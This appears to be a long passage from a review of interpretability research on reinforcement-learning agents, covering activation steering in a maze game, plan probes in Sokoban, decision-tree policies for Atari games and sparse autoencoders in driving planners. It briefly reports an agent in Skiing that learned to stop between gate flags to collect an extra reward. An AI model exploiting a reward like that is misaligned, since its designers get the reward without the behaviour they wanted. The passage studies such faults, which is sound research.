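Activation steering offers a way to edit a network without first working out which channels matter. The researchers run the network on two situations that differ in one respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. For the cheese, the calculation is

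v = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese)

A′ = A + αv

A stands for all 32,768 activations in the layer. The agent is on its starting square in both runs that produce v. The researchers add αv to the activations at every later step, where α sets the strength and direction of the edit.

With α = −1 and the agent still on its starting square, A′ is exactly what the network would compute if the cheese were absent. Once the agent moves, A changes but v does not, so the subtraction is no longer exact. It still worked well over 100 mazes, reducing the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so the effect did not come from disturbing the network in general.

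The vector seems to hide the cheese from the network rather than weaken a general drive to find cheese. In some mazes, the edited agent behaved as it did when there was no cheese, although in at least one it behaved differently. A vector from one maze worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first.

Turner, who supervised the project, produced a second vector for the corner. He opened a passage to the extreme top right of a maze, ran the network on the original and opened mazes, and subtracted the original maze's activations from the opened maze's. The paper's main text reverses this subtraction, but its appendix matches Turner's account. Adding the vector drew the agent into the corner, often in mazes other than the one it came from. At 20 times the normal strength, the policy broke down and the agent tended to move down or left. A vector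 from a very small maze sent the agent to the middle of a large one.

The researchers tried both vectors in both directions:

| Edit | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | It mostly ignores the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | Almost none |
| Add the corner vector | It goes to the corner more often |
| Subtract the corner vector | Almost none |

A designer repairing this agent would want to strengthen its pursuit of cheese or weaken its pursuit of the corner, but both of those edits failed. The two edits that worked made the agent worse at the task it was trained for.

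A reasonable explanation for the first failure is that the network already detects the cheese, so more evidence of it may change nothing. The second failure is harder to explain, and Turner wrote that he did not know the reason. A designer could still write a large value into channel 55 at the cheese's real position, but would need another system to find the cheese. Control is also poor away from the agent's usual route.

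Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked on nearly all of them, judging by plots of the agents' preferred moves. The exception was an agent trained with the cheese always in the same corner square. It never went out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to subtract.

Steering has since become a common tool for studying language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the usual method as taking the difference between two averages, one over examples that show a trait and one over examples that don't. Averaging should cancel out much of what is peculiar to any single example, an advantage that a vector from one pair of mazes lacks. Researchers also use steering to check whether a feature they have labelled affects behaviour.

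The method also works on some robots. In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), researchers took models that turn images and instructions into movements and activated neurons associated with words such as "up" and "slow". This changed how simulated robots and a real robot arm moved.

### What saliency maps add

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined a maze agent from the same set without editing it. They combined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output, with small hand-made mazes.

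With no cheese in the maze, the agent moved up with a probability of over 80%. It could have been heading for the top-right corner or simply been biased toward moving up. To test this, Trim and Grayston built a maze in which the agent could either go up or step left to get closer to its goal. It went left with a probability of 96%, which counts against a simple bias toward moving up.

They also tested whether the corner was only a stopping point on the way to the cheese by putting the agent in the corner and the cheese at the bottom left. If so, the agent should have headed for the cheese. It had a less than 10% probability of moving left, towards the cheese, and its most likely move was down, at about 51%. In another maze, the saliency map was bright near the cheese while the agent walked the opposite way. A saliency map can show that the cheese affects a decision without showing whether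 it attracts the agent.

Each of these tests used a single maze, so they are more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. Trim and Grayston found that the first layer responds to walls, paths and corners, but they could not interpret the layer that contains channel 55.

### An agent with several targets

The maze agent had only one object to find, whereas the Heist agent from the Cape Town thesis had to collect blue, green and red keys in that order. To see which object the agent preferred, the author put the three keys and the gem in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze and removed the locks. The agent still went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

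Steering vectors like those in the cheese maze worked poorly here. Adding the same number to every activation in a layer, a much cruder edit, worked better. In one late layer, adding 4.8 made the agent go to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key 52% of the time. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.3 sent it to the red key 75% of the time. Nobody could have predicted these values without trying them, which would be a serious weakness in an edit meant for a safety-critical system.

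The author found a partial explanation by following the activations through episodes. Strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as the agent collects each object. In one episode, one channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a positive number to the whole layer therefore makes the game look further along than it is, as if the agent already had the blue key. This does not explain why a large negative number sends the agent to the red key.

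The author used this finding to make a more precise edit, setting the activations that cover three arms of the cross to zero. The agent then went to the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked its way to the others. These activations are often zero in normal play, so this edit is better evidence about how the network works than one that uses an extreme value.

Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of an arm of the maze, whichever object was there. The edit therefore targets a location rather than an object, so a designer who wanted the agent to avoid the red key would have to move the edit whenever the key moved.

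### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

Sokoban agents have to plan further ahead. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in these studies have a memory, so they can keep a plan from one step to the next. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that the stored plan predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps in advance.

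In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) read such plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. For each square of the board, one kind of probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both kinds could also predict that the event would never happen.

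A probe has a list of weights, w, for each possible answer. To change the plan, the researchers added the weights for the answer they wanted to the activations g at that square:

g′ = g + w

They built levels with a short route and a long route, and the unedited agent took the short one. They then added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the edits with weights from untrained probes. The success rates depended on which of the network's three layers they edited:

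| Layer | Agent's route | Untrained baseline | Box's route | Untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent's route was easy to change, but the box's was less so. The baselines also varied widely between untrained probes, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points, so the first-layer result for boxes is not very strong. Each type had 200 levels, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

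*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026) shows that probes are not necessary. Of the 96 channels in a similar network, 59 hold parts of the planned paths. When the researchers erased what these 59 had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested 37 of the 59 channels, chosen at random, and the share fell by 41.3%.

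Writing directly into the channels for box movements changed the agent's next action as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when using a probe. For agent movements, the success rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers think probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The same study also improved an agent by editing it, which Hilton's team had left as an open problem. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards, and on larger boards its plans faded before they connected a box to a target. The researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain its memory by 1.2, which raised the largest zigzag levels it could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. Larger multipliers were unreliable. On one 40 by 40 board, the plan got stuck in a loop and the activations became chaotic.

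The researchers also found a small mismatch between the reward and how the network chooses paths. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so shorter paths are better. But the network chooses whichever path first connects a box to a target during its internal search, which is usually the shortest. The researchers got the network to choose a 13-square path over a 7-square one by starting the search with two partly finished paths.

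### Whether anyone removed an unwanted goal

None of these studies removed an unwanted goal entirely. The Sokoban edits changed the agent's route, but it still pushed boxes onto targets, as its designers intended. The Heist edits changed which object the agent went to first. In the cheese maze, the edit that came closest to removing a goal affected the one the designers wanted the agent to have.

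*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* mentions correcting misgeneralized goals only as a hope for later research. Even in this unusually well-understood network, 21 of the 96 channels have no label, and the researchers cannot explain what determines when it switches from one box to another.

The corner goal may be harder to edit than the cheese goal because the corner never moved during training. The cheese did move, so the network needed activations that could mark different positions. The network may have built the tendency to go to the corner into its weights without ever marking the corner as a destination, which would leave no marker for an engineer to find and erase. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is correct, the easiest goals to locate are those that varied in training, but a misgeneralized goal often arises because something did not vary.

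## Pong and Seaquest: rewriting a policy as a program people can edit

In the Atari game Pong, each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. Throughout training, the built-in opponent moved the same way, following the ball's height with a short delay. An agent can therefore place its own paddle by watching either the ball or the opponent, and ordinary play does not penalise watching the opponent.

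In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that trained Pong agents relied on the opponent. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and compared the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation was 99.6%, and a follow-up paper by some of the same researchers reports 99.9%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle more reliable to follow.

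The researchers then altered the game. In one version the opponent was invisible but kept playing, and in another it stood still after each return. The agents had been winning the ordinary game by about 16 points out of a possible 21, but they did no better than an agent that moves at random when the opponent was invisible.

Hiding the opponent also produces images unlike any in training, which could make a network fail for other reasons. The version with the motionless opponent is a fairer test because every object stays in view, and agents failed there too. Their behaviour fits either a goal of matching the opponent's height or a goal of returning the ball, pursued using the wrong cue.

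### What the heat maps left out

Delfosse and colleagues also made saliency maps of agents playing the ordinary game. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent tracked the ball and aimed its shots past the opponent.

Researchers make one common type of map by blurring a small patch of the image, measuring how much the network's output changes, and repeating this across the screen. Suppose an agent moves its paddle to the height 0.8e + 0.2b, where e is the opponent's height and b is the ball's. The map would highlight both the opponent and the ball, because both affect the output. With the ball at 160 pixels and the opponent at 158, the agent aims for 158.4 and returns the ball. If the opponent stands still at 60 while the ball is at 160, the agent aims for 80, and its 16-pixel-tall paddle misses. As with the cheese in the maze, the map would show that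 the opponent matters but not how the agent uses its position.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had already tested whether saliency maps explain agents' behavior. They turned each interpretation of a map into a prediction, then changed the game to see whether the prediction held.

Their first case was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Maps of a trained agent light up around a gap in the wall, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim for such gaps. They tested this by moving the bricks sideways. If the explanation were right, the bright area should have followed the gap, but it faded when they shifted the bricks left and grew stronger when they shifted them right.

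In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the map highlighted the score displayed on the screen. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways, such as freezing the score or making it count down. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the score's brightness on the map followed much the same pattern each time. The researchers also had the impression that enemies became brighter on the map as they approached the player, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed almost no such relationship.

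Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but cannot explain it without further experiments. They tested only one type of agent in two games, so their results can't show how often maps mislead. But their review found that researchers had verified only three of 46 claims based on these maps (7%).

### Removing the opponent and retraining

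Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong fault by building agents that people can inspect. These agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), turn an image into an action in three stages. First, a detector lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as their position, previous position, size and colour. Next, fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance from a paddle to the ball. Finally, an action selector chooses a move using only these named quantities. The researchers first train the selector as a small neural network with reinforcement learning, then distil it into a decision tree.

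In one Pong tree, the path to a move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. This led the team to look more closely at how the opponent moves, and then to hide the opponent.

The fix was to delete the opponent from the list of objects and train again. The new agents won by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against an invisible opponent. Because they never receive the opponent's position, they can't aim away from it, but they win with steep shots that are hard to return. Training took just under six hours. The fix also required a person to recognize that the opponent's position was unnecessary, which is easier in Pong than in traffic.

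The researchers also used the named quantities to write extra rewards. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. An extra reward for moving towards the joey produced agents that completed the level.

Skiing was less straightforward. Readable inputs made it easy to write the first extra reward, which depended on the skier's horizontal distance from the two flags of the next gate, but the agent learned to stop between the flags and collect it. The team had to add a reward for speed.

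### Copying a network into a short program

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method meant to let people correct a policy without retraining it. INTERPRETER distils a trained network into a decision tree and writes the tree as Python code.

The method first drops any input that never changes, which in Seaquest reduces 172 numbers to 54. The network then plays for 10,000 steps, and an algorithm fits a decision tree that predicts the network's actions. Next, the tree plays while the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new tree and repeats this until it has ten trees. It keeps the tree that plays best, turns each test in it into an if-else statement and merges redundant branches. This all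 takes a few minutes.

Letting the tree play is the key idea of DAgger, an older imitation method. A tree that has copied only the network's games will eventually make a mistake, reach a situation the network never got into, and have no example to follow. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) found that DAgger did better than copying the network's games on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

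INTERPRETER's trees can also test the difference between two inputs, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's, which shows whether the ball is above the paddle. A tree that tests one input at a time has to approximate the diagonal boundary between the two cases with a staircase of many tests. With the difference tests removed, none of the trees came close to the networks' scores on Atari games.

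VIPER, the method that the SCoBots team used, gets smaller trees in another way. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, reasoned that some mistakes matter much more than others, and gave each situation s a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the return expected if the agent follows the network from state s. Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a in s and then follows the network. When the ball is far away, every action leads to about the same result, so the weight is close to zero. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst action loses a point, so the weight is large. The algorithm picks training examples in proportion to their weights, so more of the tree's questions concern states where the choice of action matters most.

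On Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and end points combined) for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. This advantage may depend on the set-up, because when Kohler and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing examples inside INTERPRETER, trees of the same size did about equally well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

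### Changing one line

INTERPRETER's program for Pong has six conditional statements, and one of them used the opponent's height. Kohler and colleagues replaced that height with the ball's:

```python
if Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Ball.y <= 0.25:     # previously Enemy.y
        return "LEFT"
    else:
        return "RIGHT"
```

LEFT and RIGHT are joystick commands that move the paddle vertically. The edited program played the ordinary game as well as before, and its performance no longer dropped when the opponent stood still.

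It is unusually easy to check that this edit is complete, because no line of the new program uses the opponent's position, so that position can't affect the choice of action. By contrast, Hilton's team could only estimate how much their CoinRun agent still detected buzzsaws, which they did by running it on thousands of levels. The edit still needs testing for side effects, because the ball and the opponent are sometimes at different heights even in an ordinary game.

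The program is weaker evidence about the network it imitates. The algorithm fitted the tree to ordinary games, in which the opponent's height and the ball's height are almost interchangeable, so the tree could use one even if the network used the other. Editing the program also doesn't change the network, so the program has to replace it for the edits to affect play.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers. The manual tells players to rescue as many divers as they can, but according to Kohler and colleagues the game rewards agents for killing enemies and not for each diver they save. Neither the network nor its program brought the divers to the surface. This is a fault in the reward, so a more faithful copy of the network would have had it too. The researchers added one rule, a condition and an action, at the top of the program:

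```python
if diver_0.x > 0:          # added by hand
    return "UP"
# the original program continues from here
```

The variable seems to refer to the first diver on board. The agent saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

That is a large improvement, but the measure is generous because one rescue counts as success, while the goal in the manual is to make as many as possible. The new rule also overrides everything below it, so whenever its condition holds, the submarine goes straight up without shooting or dodging, whatever is above it. A person can see this risk by reading two lines, but finding out how much it matters requires playing the game.

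Bastani and colleagues made a similar repair in 2018. They added one question to the top of a 31-node decision tree for a simplified version of Pong, and a formal proof then showed that the tree could never lose.

### Where short programs fell short

With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games and matched them on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. The programs failed to control two other simulated robots, the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper.

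Tennis was too complicated for a single program of up to 64 nodes. Two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, did better when combined with a rule to choose between them. This worked because a person could see a natural way to divide the game.

Some of the programs are also harder to understand than their length suggests. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* calls a model "decomposable" if people can intuitively understand each input, parameter and calculation. One question in the Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height. A program for fertilising maize, which reproduced a human expert's rule perfectly, subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen. These subtractions are easy to do, but it is hard to say what the results mean.

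Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to compare four kinds of readable policy for Pong. The practitioners rated each from 0 to 10 on questions such as whether they could follow how it chose an action and whether they could check its reasons. INTERPRETER had the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust.

The study measured participants' impressions of the policies. They did not have to read the policies carefully, and they were not asked to predict an action or find a fault. A better test would give people the original Pong program and count how many notice that it depends on the opponent. All the participants were specialists, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether a doctor or a safety inspector could use such a program.

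### Should high-stakes policies be readable by design?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build interpretable models for such decisions, because explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause great harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

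Pong is a good example in favor of Rudin's side. The saliency maps looked reassuring even though the agents were relying on the wrong object, and a decision tree pointed to the problem. Hiding the opponent would have exposed the fault without a tree, but nobody seems to have thought of doing that until they saw one.

Rudin's argument does not rule out distillation when the program replaces the network, because the code is then an exact description of the policy in use. If the network stays in control and people consult the program only to understand the network, the program is another explanation that may be wrong.

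Readable policies can perform worse, by an amount that depends on the task and seems to grow with the number of inputs. The 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues is the largest comparison here, with roughly 40,000 distilled policies, though only about 400 of them played Atari games. Some small trees solved Pong, where the policy receives 20 numbers, but none of the policies solved Seaquest, where it receives 180. A tree offered the best balance of score and simplicity in Pong, while a small neural network did on a lunar landing task. The largest trees had only 128 question nodes, so a bigger one might solve Seaquest, but it would be harder to read.

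A program can match a network and still play poorly. In Delfosse and colleagues' experiments, a standard network scored 837 on Seaquest, while a human scored 20,182.

Large decision trees are hard to check completely. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 end points. If it is well balanced, each decision takes about nine tests, so a person can check a single decision quickly. But to be sure the tree will never do something, that person has to consider all 385 end points. Bastani and colleagues' tree for the HalfCheetah robot had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to realistically read in full.

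Kohler and colleagues measured these two kinds of difficulty separately, after rewriting every policy as plain Python. They estimated the effort of checking a decision by the time needed to compute one action, and the effort of reading the whole program by its size. Trees computed an action faster than neural networks, but a network could be a smaller program than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Neither measure involves people, so the results can be used to compare policies but not to show that anyone understands them.

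The most serious objection to these programs is that they depend on knowing where objects are. SCoBots and INTERPRETER both took object positions from the game's memory, which is almost perfectly accurate. A car or a hospital robot would need a detector, probably a neural network, so the program would depend on a component that people can't read. If the detector missed a pedestrian, the program would not apply its rule about pedestrians, however clear that rule was.

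Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on imperfect object data by hiding objects 5% of the time and adding random errors of about three pixels to their positions. Agents trained under these conditions did about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. But those agents used neural networks to choose actions, so the test doesn't show that decision trees would cope equally well.

A detector can also leave out information the policy needs, which makes that information unavailable to later rules. For example, it may treat the walls of Ms. Pac-Man's maze as background or omit the oxygen gauge in Seaquest.

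### Trees that drive in simulation

Driving is a harder test than Pong because the actions, such as steering and accelerating, are continuous. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) trained decision trees by reinforcement learning, without having them imitate a neural network. They reported scores up to 33% better than the alternatives, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than neural networks.

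Ordinary decision trees are hard to train this way because a small change to a question usually leaves the action unchanged, so the algorithm can't tell which way to adjust it. Earlier researchers had used "soft" trees, which answer each question with a number between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w holds their weights, b is a threshold and α controls how sharply the answer changes. After training, they kept only the input with the largest weight in each question and rounded the answers to yes or no. This conversion could sharply lower performance. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, report a soft tree that scored 464.7 at keeping a simulated car in its lane before conversion and −43,526 after it.

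Paleja and colleagues avoid the conversion. Their trees already apply yes-or-no tests to single inputs whenever they choose an action during training, but the algorithm calculates its adjustments as if the tests were soft. Each end point holds a short formula for the steering or acceleration. The table compares their trees, limited to two inputs per formula, with large neural networks and with ordinary trees trained by DAgger. Parameter counts are in brackets.

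| Task | Tree trained directly | Large network | Tree trained by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 458.5 (125) | 478.2 (69,377) | 395.2 (46) |
| Smoothing traffic on a one-lane ring | 121.9 (125) | 121.7 (77,569) | 121.5 (46) |
| Smoothing traffic on a multi-lane ring | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,011.9 (83,458) | 1,249.4 (122) |
| Smoothing traffic on a figure of eight | 1,088.6 (125) | 1,104.3 (73,473) | 1,113.8 (46) |

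The directly trained trees came close to the large networks on three tasks and beat them by about 27% on the fourth. That lead is due more to the large network's weak score than to the tree's strength, because a smaller network with 3,266 parameters scored 1,239.5 on the same task, about 3% behind the tree. The imitation tree had the best score in the table on the figure of eight but was clearly worse at keeping in lane, so neither method is always better.

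Paleja and colleagues also tried their trees on simulated stretches of two American motorways and in a demonstration with 14 small robot cars. In a study, 34 participants rated the trees easier to work through, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks.

These trees receive the exact position and speed of every vehicle in the traffic tasks and measurements of the lane and the car in the lane-keeping task, and none of them uses camera images.

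## Driving planners: finding and switching off learned concepts

Paleja's decision trees had exact data on the traffic or the lane. A car on a real road has to work this out from cameras and other sensors, and many developers now train one large network to do the whole job. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025), which presents a driving model, describes such "end-to-end" models as networks that turn raw sensor data directly into vehicle motion. Older systems had separate modules for perceiving the scene, predicting what other road users would do and planning a path. Engineers could test each module on its own, which they can't do with a single network.

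In 2026, two research groups looked for readable concepts inside end-to-end planners. One group also switched some off, as Hilton's team did with the buzzsaw detector in CoinRun, but did so to improve the driving.

### How much reinforcement learning goes into a driving model

Much of the training is imitation. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's model learns from recordings. One part of the model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a sentence about what the car should do and why. It learns to make the sentences in its training data more probable. A second part generates the path. For each recorded action a, the developers mix in random noise ε:

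z = (1 − t)ε + ta

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives z and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded action. On the road, it starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until it has a path. Training always treats the recorded driver's action as the one to imitate, whether or not it was the best choice.

NVIDIA's researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for the quality of its written reasoning, the quality of its paths and how well the two matched. In simulation, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that only predicted paths.

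The reward can encourage imitation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a planner trained on about 100,000 recorded scenes. Its reward rises as its path gets closer to the recorded one, and the other parts of the reward concern its written reasoning. Unlike the CoinRun agent, this planner does not learn from the consequences of its own driving.

The planners in the two main editing studies also learned from recordings. They predict a score for each of many possible paths and choose the path with the best score. Some researchers call one version of this approach "offline reinforcement learning", because the training also scores paths that the recorded driver did not take.

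The editing methods need only the activations of a trained network, so they should carry over to reinforcement learning agents, but the findings may not. A planner that learns from recordings picks up whatever tends to occur together in them, while an agent that learns by acting can also discover ways to exploit its reward. Some of the planners are also easier to study in one respect, because they predict separate scores for factors such as collisions and traffic lights. A typical reinforcement learning policy gives only action probabilities and perhaps one value estimate.

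### Sparse autoencoders

In CoinRun, a single channel often corresponded to one kind of object, but in larger networks each activation usually contributes to several concepts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a network represents far more quantities than a layer has activations, so each activation has to help represent many of them.

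A sparse autoencoder, which researchers also tried on the Sokoban and Heist agents, is a second network that tries to separate these quantities. They train it on the activations x of the finished model:

z = ReLU(TopK(Wx))

x̂ = Dz

The first step multiplies the activations by a table of weights W to get one number for each feature. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative numbers to zero. The result z is a short list of active features and their strengths. The second step rebuilds the activations from z. Each column of D is one feature's pattern of activations, and x̂ is the sum of the active features' patterns, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Training adjusts W and D to make the error ‖x − x̂‖² small.

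Suppose a layer has two activations, and the autoencoder has learned the pattern (0.8, 0.6) for a car ahead and (0, 1) for a red light. When the activations are (1.6, 2.2), the autoencoder can rebuild them as 2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0, 1). The second activation reflects both the car and the light, but the features separate them. To switch off "car ahead", a researcher changes its strength from 2 to 0 and passes (0, 1) to the rest of the network.

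People name the autoencoder's features, usually by looking at the scenes in which each feature is most active. The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals, so inserting an autoencoder changes the model even if nobody switches a feature off.

### A car ahead and a traffic light

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied this method to two planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS predicts a separate score for each aspect of driving, including progress, collisions, staying in the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. They put the autoencoder just before the part of the network that calculates these scores.

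The researchers grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes, then looked at those scenes. One group responded to a car ahead, and the features in it differed in how sensitive they were to the car's distance, type and colour. Another feature responded to yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene where the planner chose to go straight, this feature was strongly active but lowered the score of the chosen path.

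To find out how the features affect the scores, Motzkus and Bernhard replaced a feature's strength with its average and measured the change in each score:

influence of feature i on score h = average of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ set to its average)|

The "car ahead" features influenced every score. Most of this influence is reasonable, since the car in front limits how far the planner's car can go. For paths that would hit the car in front, the features had much more influence on the collision scores, as they should.

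But one "car ahead" feature also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the recordings, where a car close in front often means there is a junction or traffic light. The planner may therefore be using the car as a substitute for the light, much as the Pong agents used the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

This could matter when a car reaches a red light with no other car in front. We cannot tell from the measurement whether the planner would then fail, because it gives only the size of the influence, not its direction. It also uses only the ten scenes in which each feature is most active. A more direct test would show the planner scenes with a red light but no cars, and scenes with cars but no light, but the study doesn't report one.

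The other planner, iPad, did not use its rear camera. Removing the camera's image changed none of the features, and the researchers found that the camera had no measurable effect on the output. They suggest that the training data never made the camera necessary. One possible reason is that the benchmark counts only collisions that the car itself causes, and many of those involve something in front, although a driver still needs to know what is behind when changing lanes.

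### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then looked for features that might be making GTRS drive badly. One, number 177, had a negative influence on several scores, and two others were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero and tested the planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic scenes. Higher scores are better in every row:

| Measure | Autoencoder inserted | Three features off |
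|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524, so inserting the autoencoder lowered the score by about 0.03. Switching off the three features then raised it by about 0.10, for a net gain of 0.07.

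The edit reduced collisions substantially, but it also reduced progress by 16%. A planner that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit something or leave the road, so some of the improvement may come from general caution rather than from removing a mistake. In the published examples, the edited planner replaced risky, fast paths with slower ones that kept to the lane. The slower path is often the right choice, but a car that hesitates too much can also be a hazard.

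It is also hard to know how much of the gain is due to these particular features. The researchers had tried several autoencoders before choosing one, and measured the overall score with each inserted and nothing switched off:

| Features | Active at once | Variance explained | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | – | – | 0.524 |
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
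| 256 (chosen) | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The largest of these autoencoders raised the score above the original planner's without any edit. Another lowered it by more than 0.1, even though it rebuilt the activations more accurately than the smallest one. Small, unplanned changes to this layer can evidently move the score substantially in either direction. A useful control would be to switch off three random features many times and count how often the score rises by 0.10, but the study doesn't report one.

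The paper also does not say what the three features respond to. Hilton's team knew they were removing a buzzsaw detector, so they could predict which failures would increase. Here the researchers chose features for their effect on the scores. Removing them may have improved the planner, but without a description of these features, nobody can predict in which situations the car will need them. The "car ahead" feature that influenced the traffic-light score was not one of the three, so that suspected fault remains.

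### A planner with one camera

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a smaller planner that uses only a front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight on). It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and predicts how far each will be from the path the human driver took. The measure is the average displacement error:

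ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

ŷₜ is the planned position at time t, yₜ is the recorded position, and T is 20 because there are four positions per second. The planner averaged 1.40 metres on recordings published by Waymo, which was slightly better than three comparable planners.

The researchers trained an autoencoder with 384 features on the planner's last internal layer before it proposes paths. They then grouped features that were often active together. The four resulting groups corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group gave the correct route instruction 98.3% of the time.

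The 98.3% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The route instruction is one of the planner's inputs, so the groups recovered information the researchers had given it directly. Most of the scenes were also straight driving. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, which can average 98.3% only if between about 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always guessing "straight" would have been right that often. The result does show that the autoencoder kept the instruction in a form that people can find without knowing where to look.

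Gagvani and colleagues tested how much the features depend on the camera by running 9,000 images through the planner with every combination of three route instructions and two motion histories. The image, alone or in combination with the other inputs, accounted for about a third of the variation in the features. The instruction and the car's own motion, without the image, accounted for the other two thirds.

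They also used an image editor to change traffic lights from green to red and to add stop signs or pedestrians. In one example, the planner stopped for a red light, and a few features changed sharply. If a feature that responds to a red light helps cause the stop, then turning it up by hand while the light is still green should also make the car brake.

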